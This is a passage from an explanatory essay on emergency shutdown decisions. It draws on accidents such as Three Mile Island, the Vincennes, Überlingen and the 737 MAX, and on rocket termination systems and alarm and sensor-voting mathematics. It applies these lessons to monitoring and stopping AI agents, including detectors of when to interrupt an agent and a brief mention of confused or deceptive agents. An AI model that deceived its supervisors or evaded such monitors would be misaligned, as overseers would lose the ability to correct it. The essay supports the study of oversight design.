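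The pressure was falling at the same time, from which the operators should have inferred that water was escaping. But more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The operators noticed the rising level and acted on it promptly, but failed to understand what it meant.

More time alone did not correct the operators' mistake. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until staff closed a backup valve. By then the core was overheating. The suggestion apparently came from a supervisor arriving for the next shift, who had not spent two hours assuming that the first valve was shut. The commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

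The people on duty that night do not deserve all the blame. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the emergency cooling because the pressuriser level was rising. That reactor was running at low power, and the crew found the open valve after about 20 minutes, so little harm resulted. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues that it could happen again, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island. The same reading had misled two crews with similar training, so a more careful operator might well have made the same mistake.

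The reactor's automatic shutdown worked, but the operators stopped the equipment protecting the reactor. Britain's rule against undoing a safety system's correct action is meant to prevent this error. Supervisors of AI agents might make a similar error by switching off a monitoring program because they think its alarms are false.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. After it failed to answer radio warnings, the captain fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

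A US Navy investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared what the crew said with what the ship's computers had recorded. The airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code, but crew members told the captain it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. One operator had briefly picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The investigators thought that once some of the crew believed they were facing a fighter, they unconsciously fitted later information to that belief. They called this "scenario fulfillment".

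The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire, while also directing the battle with the gunboats. The investigators judged his decision reasonable given what he had been told. The commander of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had tracked the same aircraft and concluded that it was not a threat, so the situation did not lead everyone to the same mistake.

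*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected this. The Navy's findings support a narrower claim, that Aegis supplied the right altitude and the civilian code. The crew had to work out what kind of aircraft it was, and they misread or misreported some of the data. A clearer display of whether the aircraft was climbing might have helped more than greater trust in the computer.

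The captain of the Vincennes was deciding whether to fire, so holding fire was the equivalent of a shutdown. Petrov doubted his warning and waited, but the captain believed he could lose his ship if he waited. The law and many military policies rely on a human decision to prevent this kind of attack. Here an experienced officer who was listening to his crew made that decision, and it did not prevent the attack.

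### Advice from a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automation more than its reliability justifies. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when it should be followed. If a machine advises a supervisor when to stop a system, automation bias can cause both false trips and missed trips, while algorithm aversion can make her ignore a correct warning.

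Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten test rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the recommendation was correct and whether the adviser was described as thoroughly tested or still in training.

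Participants changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations. The estimated chance of switching after advice from the AI was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, though. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, little better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser described as well tested.

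In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials in which the advice was correct in the total. Looking only at trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

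Both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they followed bad advice, with the cadets rejecting it in about 44% of trials and the public in about 45%. The cadets rejected correct advice 229 times and followed bad advice 20 times. If supervisors behaved the same way, they would often ignore correct advice from a machine that could only recommend a shutdown.

The experiment probably exaggerates this problem. Participants had already answered when they saw the advice, which gave them a reason to defend their answer, whereas a supervisor often hears the alarm before making a judgment. Kahn and colleagues also say they can't separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their own answers. They also can't show that West Point's training made cadets better at resisting bad advice, especially since the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. No participant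 was in danger, and the experiment could not detect errors of omission.

Those errors matter because a supervisor's machine will normally be right, and people check a reliable machine less than an unreliable one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

### When to interrupt an AI agent

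With an aircraft there is a correct answer, but it can be harder to say when someone should have interrupted an AI agent. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) gave three trained people a record of an agent fixing a software bug in 56 steps. Working separately from the same written instructions, they marked each step at which someone should have told the agent to pause, reflect on its approach or clarify what it was confused about.

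They marked 8, 6 and 15 steps. All three never chose the same step, and only six steps were marked by two of them. Modgil measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement observed with the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − (0.2738 ÷ 0.2874) ≈ 0.05

A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. The instruction to pause was the closest to a shutdown. One person marked it four times, another marked it once and the third never marked it.

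Modgil also tested four kinds of automatic detector, and none could reliably pick the moments that one of the three people had marked. One detector estimated how frustrated a human programmer would be and signalled an interruption when the estimate passed a threshold. Over five runs, its rules fired on between 39% and 83% of the steps. Modgil first thought this happened because the agents failed to recover from setbacks, but later found that the detector itself was the cause, because it could not register recovery and its frustration score never decayed. When Modgil used AI models to judge each step instead, a small model never flagged a step for interruption. Larger models sometimes did, but their choices matched the person's poorly, and one gave noticeably different results when Modgil repeated the test.

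This small study had only one labelled run, and one of the three people had to start again after marking 53 of the 56 steps because of a misunderstanding about the task. The agent eventually fixed the bug, so there was no disaster to spot. Three people would probably agree much better about an agent that was deleting a customer database. But the people in this study had no alarms to deal with and no deadline of seconds, so stress can't explain their disagreement. A company that tells its supervisors to stop an agent "when it goes wrong" may find that each of them interprets this differently, and it will have trouble counting their missed trips if they can't agree on when a stop was due.

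### When experience helps

Other research gives a better impression of human judgement. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 fire commanders, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult fires. The commanders rarely compared options. In about four decisions out of five, they recognised a familiar type of situation, thought of a suitable action and took it. If they had time, they first imagined what would happen and looked for problems.

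In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew were spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The fire didn't respond as it should have, and the living room was hotter and quieter than he expected. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The fire had been in a basement he didn't know about. His order was a kind of shutdown, made before he understood the fault. It shows that people can sometimes skip the slow step of diagnosis, because noticing that a situation doesn't match their expectations may be enough reason to stop.

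Klein's evidence has the weakness of all famous saves, because it comes from incidents that the commanders chose and remembered. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors that intuition produces, and he and Klein tried to work out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they largely didn't. They agree that intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold:

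1. The environment is regular enough for the available signs to indicate what will happen next.
2. The person has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those signs.

Firefighting meets the first condition reasonably well because fires follow physical laws. Predicting the price of a single share does not, even for an experienced trader. Kahneman and Klein also warn that a person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is sound. The Three Mile Island operators had practised watching the pressuriser level, but their training had misled them about what the level meant during a leak. The Vincennes crew had trained for attacks by aircraft, but few crews ever face a real attack and learn whether they identified the aircraft correctly.

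A drone pilot who flies the same aircraft every day can meet both conditions for common faults, as could the shuttle controllers, who rehearsed engine failures in a simulator. A person supervising AI agents will find it harder, because harmful actions may be rare and she may never learn whether an agent she stopped was about to do damage. A company could give her practice by planting faults in test runs and telling her straight away which ones she missed. But if the company then replaces the model with one that fails in different ways, some of what she has learned may no longer apply, though she may feel as sure of herself as before.

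## How well automatic triggers have performed

A computer stays fast without practice and can check the same reading many times a second without lapses in attention. The best evidence of whether it also makes good decisions comes from cases where a machine took over decisions from people. The US military has handed over such decisions with fighter jets and rockets. Accident investigators have also studied automatic systems that failed, including three that contributed to the deaths of more than 400 people.

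### An F-16 that pulls itself up

*Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article for the US Air Force's magazine, describes a training flight in which a student pilot turned his F-16 so hard that he blacked out. The jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds, while his instructor radioed him to recover. Less than four seconds before impact, an automatic system rolled the jet upright and made it climb. *Auto GCAS*, an account of the system by its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, adds that the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

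The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works in five steps:

1. It predicts the jet's path from its position, altitude and performance.
2. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain, stored on board.
3. If the path runs into the ground, it warns the pilot.
4. If the pilot doesn't respond, it waits until the last moment at which the jet can still recover, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.
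5. Once the jet is on a safe path, it returns control to the pilot.

The pilot can override it. The wait in the fourth step reduces false alarms. Suppose a jet will hit a hillside in ten seconds and needs three seconds to pull out. The system does not intervene for the first seven, and a pilot who is diving on purpose will normally have pulled up by then. But waiting leaves little time to make up for an error in the map or the jet's estimated position.

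The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Fighter pilots often fly low and in close formation, where a needless climb could itself cause a crash. Pilots would also have good reason to switch off a system that kept taking over the controls.

The system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force nearly gave it up, halting the programme because of a study of past accidents. In 2003, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed that study and found that it counted accidents without the flying hours needed to calculate rates. When he added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical faults.

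In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 flights without a failure. This is a strong result, but it is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 560. If p is the chance of failure on each fly-up, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1,670, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0018. This calculation assumes the tests resembled real emergencies.

Counts of the lives saved by automatic ground collision avoidance vary by source and date. Shapiro reports four saves by 2016, when the Air Force had the system on more than 600 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed it with Lockheed Martin and NASA, later credited it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent save in July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin claims 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.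 These two higher totals are undated, so they may include later saves.

Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes a Taiwanese pilot who blacked out in December 2025 in an F-16 that didn't have it. He fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000, woke after repeated calls from another pilot, and flew home. Some of the American pilots might also have woken in time, although the student with less than four seconds left probably wouldn't have. Other Taiwanese pilots died after blacking out in 2020 and 2022.

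AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, but doesn't explain the figure. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. An AFRL specialist who is a retired F-16 pilot says the system has "essentially solved" the problem on the F-16s that received it first. The record is incomplete because neither AFRL nor Lockheed Martin reports, alongside the saves, how many crashes the system failed to prevent or how many times it climbed for no reason.

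Mapes calculated that every dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft, not counting the pilots' lives. He made that forecast while arguing for the system, about ten years before it entered service. At least one later forecast was too low. In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save ten pilots over the F-16 fleet's remaining life, but AFRL counted eleven saved by July 2020.

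Other air forces have had to pay for the system before knowing how it will perform on their own aircraft. Taiwan's older F-16s have partly analogue flight controls, so engineers had to develop a new version of the system for them. In January 2026, after another of these jets crashed into the sea, the defence minister promised to equip the whole fleet by the end of 2027. A former instructor warned against blaming the crash on the missing system, because it depends on the jet's mission computer and can't work if that fails. Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract that Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* values at tens of millions of dollars. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported in December that installation would begin soon.

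Auto GCAS shows that a machine can take over a decision from a person within seconds and usually get it right, but it doesn't shut anything down. The engine keeps running, the mission can continue, and a false alarm normally means a few seconds of unwanted climbing. The closest equivalent for an AI agent would be a program that blocked one dangerous deletion and then let the agent carry on. Blocking a single action is easier to get right than deciding to end the whole task.

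### Handing over the key

A rocket's flight termination system ends the mission. At Cape Canaveral in Florida, safety staff traditionally watched each launch from a console. If the rocket went the wrong way, "they would actually turn a key and destroy the rocket", a Space Force colonel says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*. An autonomous flight safety system (AFSS) gives that decision to a computer on the rocket. AFSS is the closest existing case of a military letting a machine decide to destroy something for safety.

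Safety staff still decide when a rocket should be destroyed, but they do so by writing rules before the flight, when they have time to test them. The Air Force Safety Center's *Vandenberg Safety Team Earns Highest Rating, Sets Standard for Space Launch Safety* describes how staff at Vandenberg, the main launch base in California, simulate thousands of possible trajectories to decide where the destruct lines should run. During the flight, the onboard computer checks the rocket's data against the rules and fires the explosives if the rocket breaks one.

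The journalist Jonathan O'Callaghan quotes a NASA official who says a person typically takes three to five seconds to decide whether to end a flight, while an autonomous system takes milliseconds. A rocket moving at 1 kilometre a second covers 3 to 5 kilometres while a person decides, so safety staff who rely on a person have to leave a wider margin around towns. An autonomous system on board can also keep working after the rocket passes over the horizon, where cameras and antennas at the launch site can't follow it.

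O’Callaghan's list of notable launches shows how people handled the same decision:

- In 1996, a Chinese Long March rocket veered off course and crashed near a village. The government reported six deaths, but others put the number in the hundreds. According to a retired US Air Force officer, the launch team chose not to use the destruct system because they feared hitting valuable buildings near the pad.
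- In 1998, a Titan IV lost control about 40 seconds after launch from Florida, and safety staff destroyed it at 45 seconds.
- In 2017, a safety officer in New Zealand ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron because its data had stopped arriving. The rocket was fine. A programming error in equipment on the ground had cut off the data.
- In 2018, an Ariane 5 flew in the wrong direction from French Guiana and passed over the town of Kourou. It still put its satellites into orbit, though not the planned one.

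An onboard system would not have made the mistake with the Electron, because it doesn't depend on sending data to the ground. On the Long March, a machine would have followed whatever rule people had written, and a team that valued the buildings more than the village might have written a bad rule. The Ariane is harder to judge, because a strict rule might have destroyed two satellites that reached orbit, but the people of Kourou were lucky that the rocket kept working.

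SpaceX made the first launch with an autonomous termination system on 19 February 2017, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System*. Responsibility for the termination decision had moved to Wayne Monteith, the general in charge of the launch range, who had approved the system. He told O'Callaghan that it was "very tense", because if something had gone wrong, "I was the one who approved it".

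In November 2019, General Jay Raymond, who was about to become the first head of the Space Force, ordered launch companies using the two main ranges to convert to automatic triggers by 1 October 2025. His stated reasons were resilience, lower costs and the capacity for more launches (Defense Daily, 2020). He didn't claim that officers were making bad decisions. The order is therefore good evidence that the military considers automatic triggers safe enough, but weaker evidence that they work better than officers.

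The Air Force expected some companies to resist automated flight safety systems. In Defense Daily's *Air Force Anticipates Resistance Toward Automated Launch Flight Safety System*, the colonel in charge of the range network said her biggest challenge was a few reluctant customers. They already had working systems and fixed budgets, and she said they would not "want to make that leap". Inside Defense also reported an optimistic Air Force forecast that every certified launch provider would convert by the end of 2023.

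Schill (2026), a Space Force officer, reports in *Enabling Massive Gains in U.S. Launch Frequency* that adoption of automatic triggers has been "far from uniform". United Launch Alliance, an older rival of SpaceX, obtained waivers for a small number of launches after the 2025 deadline, and some military test programmes could not convert. A second order, in August 2023, kept the ground-based destruct equipment running until October 2030, a date Raymond's order had already set for existing test programmes. After that, anyone who still wants a person to trigger the destruct command will have to provide the equipment.

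These delays reduce the savings. One commander estimated that a launch with the old method needs about 16 range systems and an autonomous one about five, and the Space Force expected to free 13 staff once everyone had converted. Crews could also take 72 hours to set up the old equipment for the next rocket, a greater problem now that the two ranges have gone from about 10 launches a year to more than 100. But the Space Force has to keep maintaining radios and antennas, which salt air and gnawing animals damage, for as long as one customer needs them, so much of the saving comes only when the last customer converts. Schill says the service has passed the recurring costs on to its customers in the meantime.

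### Forty seconds over the Gulf

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched Starship with its booster for the first time. Elon Musk said afterwards that the rocket lost steering 85 seconds into the flight. According to a letter from the FAA (2023) to the company, the rocket strayed from its expected path, the autonomous system issued a destruct command, and Starship broke up after "an unexpected delay". Musk estimated the delay at about 40 seconds, Foust reports in *Starship after the dust settles*. Foust also writes that controllers sent the command, but the FAA and SpaceX both say the system sent it automatically.

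The detonators fired as SpaceX expected, but the explosion didn't tear the tanks open quickly enough. Musk said the rocket needed more detonation cord, and that thicker air at lower altitude probably helped break the rocket apart. The wreckage fell into the Gulf of Mexico and hurt nobody, but it might have hurt people if the rocket had turned towards land soon after lift-off.

The system triggered correctly, but the rocket didn't break up until about 40 seconds after it crossed the line. If an officer had taken five seconds to turn a key, the rocket would have broken up at about 45 seconds, so the machine's speed made very little difference. The mishap report listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the autonomous system, and SpaceX installed a new system before the next flight. SpaceX said that on that flight, in November 2023, the new system detected that the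 upper stage had broken a rule and destroyed the stage.

### Opposite orders over Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a DHL cargo plane and a Russian airliner carrying many schoolchildren were flying towards each other at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. Each had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and directs one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots have to carry out these instructions themselves.

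About 43 seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued commands for the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian co-pilot pointed out the command to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The cargo crew followed its TCAS command and descended too. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board.

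TCAS had detected the danger and selected compatible manoeuvres, and the planes would have moved apart if both crews had followed them. The fault lay in the rules for what to do when a person's instructions conflict with the machine's. Germany's accident investigators found in 2004 that the international rules, the manufacturer's guidance and the airline's manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller also didn't know which manoeuvres TCAS had given the crews. He was working alone at two screens, and maintenance had disabled part of his own warning system and the main telephone lines, so staff at another control centre who saw the danger could not ring him.

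TCAS also couldn't reliably reverse its instructions when one crew did the opposite of what it had told them. It didn't reverse them while both planes were descending at nearly the same height. Engineers later corrected this, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets the rules for airlines, made it clear that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise.

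Some reactors can be stopped by either a person or a machine, which works because both orders lead to the same safe state. The Überlingen accident shows why that design may not suit other systems. Climbing and descending were each safe only if the other plane did the opposite, so two sources of orders were more dangerous than one. A company that lets both an employee and a program control an AI agent should worry about this too if one can tell the agent to undo its changes while the other tells it to finish them.

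### Patriot batteries in Iraq

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile because of its speed and direction of flight.

A British board of inquiry found several causes. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's signal, was probably not working. The Patriot's definition of an anti-radar missile was broad enough to include a friendly jet coming in to land, because it covered many types found worldwide, most of which Iraq was not known to have. The battery also lacked its own communications equipment, which would have given it a fuller picture of the aircraft nearby.

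A person made the final decision to fire. According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, much longer than the ten seconds in Viteznik's account of the same case. But their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had taught them little about false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Their approval was a weak safeguard because they had hardly any information that the machine didn't have.

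Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre explains that radars close to one another had probably interfered and produced a false missile track. A commander ordered the battery to ready its launchers, intending only to prepare, but the crew had left the system in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

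The Patriots also worked against missiles. According to a 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, they engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements were clear successes and the ninth was probably one. But a rule that works well in a heavy missile attack can be dangerous when almost everything in the sky is friendly, and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same campaign. If the software had misclassified only one in 10,000 of those flights as a missile, it would have made about four such errors, and friendly aircraft would have made up nearly a third of the "missiles" on its screens (4 ÷ 13 ≈ 31%).

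If an AI company's agents take a million actions a day, far more of those actions will be harmless than harmful, so even an accurate detector may stop agents mostly by mistake. The Patriot crews could not tolerate false alarms because theirs killed people, but the company can tolerate mistaken stops if each one causes little disruption.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which made its nose more likely to rise in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added a program called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the plane meeting the air at too steep an angle. Each plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

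On 29 October 2018, a sensor measuring the angle between the wings and the oncoming air read about 21 degrees too high on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS, the plane's automatic flight-control software, pushed the nose down. The pilots brought it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, the same type of sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, MCAS again pushed the nose down, and the plane crashed, killing 157 people.

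The two crashes involved failures in the sensing, the trigger rule and the manual override. A second sensor would have shown that the first might be wrong. Under the rule, every activation counted as a new emergency, so MCAS could keep pushing the nose down however often the pilots resisted. Pilots could switch off the motor that MCAS used, and a Lion Air crew facing the same fault had done this the day before the first crash and landed safely. But Boeing had not explained MCAS in the pilots' manuals. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor, but at their speed they could not turn the manual wheel hard enough to raise the nose. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

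Boeing had relied on pilots to correct a malfunction within about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, and that Boeing had classed the result as catastrophic. The previous section's driving studies suggest that four seconds is optimistic even when people know what has gone wrong. The faulty automatic system in effect depended on a human trigger, and Boeing had not given pilots enough time or information to act.

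Before the planes returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and switch itself off if they disagreed by more than a few degrees. It now acts only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. These changes bring it closer to Auto GCAS, whose designers ranked not causing harm above preventing the accident.

### Dangers that are easy to measure

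| Case | Time available | Quality of sensing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 student pilot | Less than 4 seconds | Good: known position, mapped ground | The jet recovered |
| Starship, 2023 | Enough, over open sea | Good enough to detect the stray path | Command sent, break-up about 40 seconds late |
| Überlingen, 2002 | About 50 seconds from the first cockpit warning | Good | Conflicting orders; 71 deaths |
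| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | Poor: no identification signal, broad missile profile | Friendly aircraft destroyed; 2 deaths |
| Lion Air 737 MAX, 2018 | About 4 seconds, by Boeing's assumption | Poor: one faulty sensor | Program overpowered the crew; 189 deaths |

Good sensing mattered more than available time. The F-16's computer had the least time and did best, while the Patriot crew had about a minute but badly misleading information. Good sensing was not enough, though, because Überlingen and Starship failed at later steps. Five cases can't establish a general rule, and investigators studied most of them because something had gone wrong. A count of accidents leaves out the many flights on which TCAS gave useful orders.

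The record of successes is also biased toward easy cases, because engineers install automatic triggers where the danger is easy to measure. For example, the ground doesn't move, so engineers can map it years in advance, and a rocket's destruct line is a set of coordinates. People keep the decisions that are harder to put into numbers, which makes their record look worse by comparison.

Suppose a company faces ten equally common kinds of danger. An automatic trigger would catch 99% of cases in three of them, which are easy to measure, but only 60% in the other seven. If the company automates only those three, it can truthfully report a 99% success rate. If it then trusts that figure and automates all ten, the rate will drop to about 72% (0.3 × 99 + 0.7 × 60 = 71.7). If people catch 80% of cases in the other seven, the company would do better to keep them for those, even though 80% is lower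 than the trigger's reported 99%.

Collisions between aircraft are the second largest cause of F-16 losses. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) has developed a system that prevents them with the same kind of last-moment manoeuvre used to avoid the ground, and it passed flight tests in 2017. But because other aircraft move, each jet has to receive their positions and speeds over a fast, encrypted radio link, and AFRL said some years later that no suitable link was available. Without that data, the Air Force could not put the system into service. Ground avoidance, which needs only a map and the jet's own position, had been in use since 2014.

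Supervision of AI agents will probably develop in the same order. A company that starts with limits on spending and deleted files may soon have an excellent record, but that record would not show whether a program can recognise a confused or deceptive agent. Modgil's detectors did badly at choosing when to interrupt an agent. A company could compare the program and its human supervisors more fairly by testing both on the same difficult cases before deciding which should have the authority to shut an agent down.

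## Building a dependable shutdown, and what it costs

Whether a program or a supervisor has the authority to stop an agent, the company has to decide how much evidence of danger justifies a stop. It also needs equipment that will stop both the agent and any work it has handed to other programs.

### How much evidence is enough

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C_F the cost of a false trip and C_M the cost of a missed one. Stopping is a mistake only when there is no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. Carrying on is a mistake only when there is danger, so its expected cost is p × C_M. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

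p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (C_F + C_M) > C_F, so the system should stop when

p > C_F ÷ (C_F + C_M)

The threshold for shutting down is a 50% chance of danger if a missed trip and a false one are equally bad, but a small chance is enough if a missed trip is far worse.

Even when an alarm is accurate, p can be low. Suppose a system is in danger for 1 hour in every 10,000, and its alarm sounds in 99% of the dangerous hours and 0.1% of the safe ones. In a million hours, the alarm will sound in 99 of the 100 dangerous hours and about 1,000 of the 999,900 safe ones. Only 99 of the roughly 1,100 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

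If a missed trip does 100 times as much harm as a false one, the threshold is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%, and the system should stop at every alarm. Over the million hours, stopping causes 1,000 false trips, while ignoring the alarms would do as much harm as 9,900. If a missed trip does only 5 times as much harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%, and the system should keep running. Stopping at every alarm would still cause 1,000 false trips, but it would prevent only as much harm as 495 of them do. The same alarm might therefore justify halting an agent that makes a bank's payments but not one that sorts photographs.

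An operator who needs a probability above 9% before acting can look for a second sign. If another alarm is equally accurate and fails independently of the first, the probability rises to about 99% when it also sounds and falls to about 0.1% when it stays silent. But waiting for it uses part of the time budget.

The formula's result depends on its inputs, and the frequency of danger is often the hardest to estimate. If danger occurs in 1 hour of 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, about half the alarms are real, but if it occurs in 1 hour of 100,000, only about 1% are. A company with a new kind of agent may not know this frequency to within a factor of ten. C_M is also hard to express in money when the harm is deaths, although the formula needs only the ratio between the two costs.

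### Two out of three

Engineers can get a second opinion without waiting by fitting three sensors and stopping the system when any two signal danger. If each sensor gives a false signal 1% of the time and the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two do so together is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

The calculation multiplies by 3 because any of three pairs of sensors could be wrong. If each sensor also misses 1% of real dangers, the same calculation gives the chance of a missed trip.

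| Arrangement | False trips | Missed trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either can stop the system | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, a designer can reduce either missed shutdowns or needless ones, but only by roughly doubling the other. Adding a third sensor and shutting down when any two agree reduces both, which is why two-out-of-three voting is common in industrial plants.

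These figures depend on the sensors failing independently, but sensors often don't. They may share a power supply, a manufacturing fault or a program, and a common-cause failure can then disable them all. If one in twenty false signals comes from a cause that affects all three sensors, those shared failures occur 0.05% of the time, and the total rises from 0.03% to about 0.08%. Adding more sensors of the same kind won't reduce the rate of shared failures. Three of the six pump-temperature sensors failed during a single Challenger ascent in 1985.

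The usual remedy is to measure the danger in different ways, such as checking a pump's vibration as well as its temperature. AI monitors need similar variety, since three copies of one model will tend to overlook the same things. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026), a paper from Australia's national science agency, recommends "diverse supervisors", which are people or AI systems that use different models, evidence or methods. Lu warns that agreement among them doesn't establish safety, because they may all rely on the same false information. Comparing their views also takes computing power, staff and time, so if a test could affect real systems or people outside it, Lu would stop the test without waiting for the supervisors to agree.

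### Failure on demand

The kill switch at Goodwood had reportedly passed its test before the flight, but it failed when the crew needed it. Shutdown equipment sits idle for most of its life, so a fault can stay hidden until an emergency. Engineers therefore estimate its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when called on. For a single channel, meaning one complete path from signal to stop, the estimate is

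probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The failure rate counts only hidden faults that would prevent a shutdown. The formula divides by two because such a fault is equally likely to appear at any time between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

If a cut-off switch develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average and technicians test it every year, the probability that it won't work when needed is 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. Testing it every five years raises this to 1 in 40, and testing it monthly lowers it to about 1 in 2,400.

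IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels. For equipment that has to act no more than once a year, they are:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

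The switch falls in the range for level 1, 2 or 3 depending only on how often technicians test it. To qualify, it would also have to meet the standard's requirements for how engineers design the hardware and develop the software. Software doesn't wear out, so a bug may be present from the first day and survive every test that doesn't trigger it. For equipment that acts more often, as an AI agent's spending limit might, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour instead.

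The formula also assumes that each test finds every fault. A crew that tests a radio kill switch while standing beside the drone learns little about whether it works a kilometre away. If the yearly test finds only 90% of faults, the other 10% can build up over the equipment's life. Over 20 years, the average probability of failure becomes 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 20 ÷ 2 = 0.0145, about three times the original estimate.

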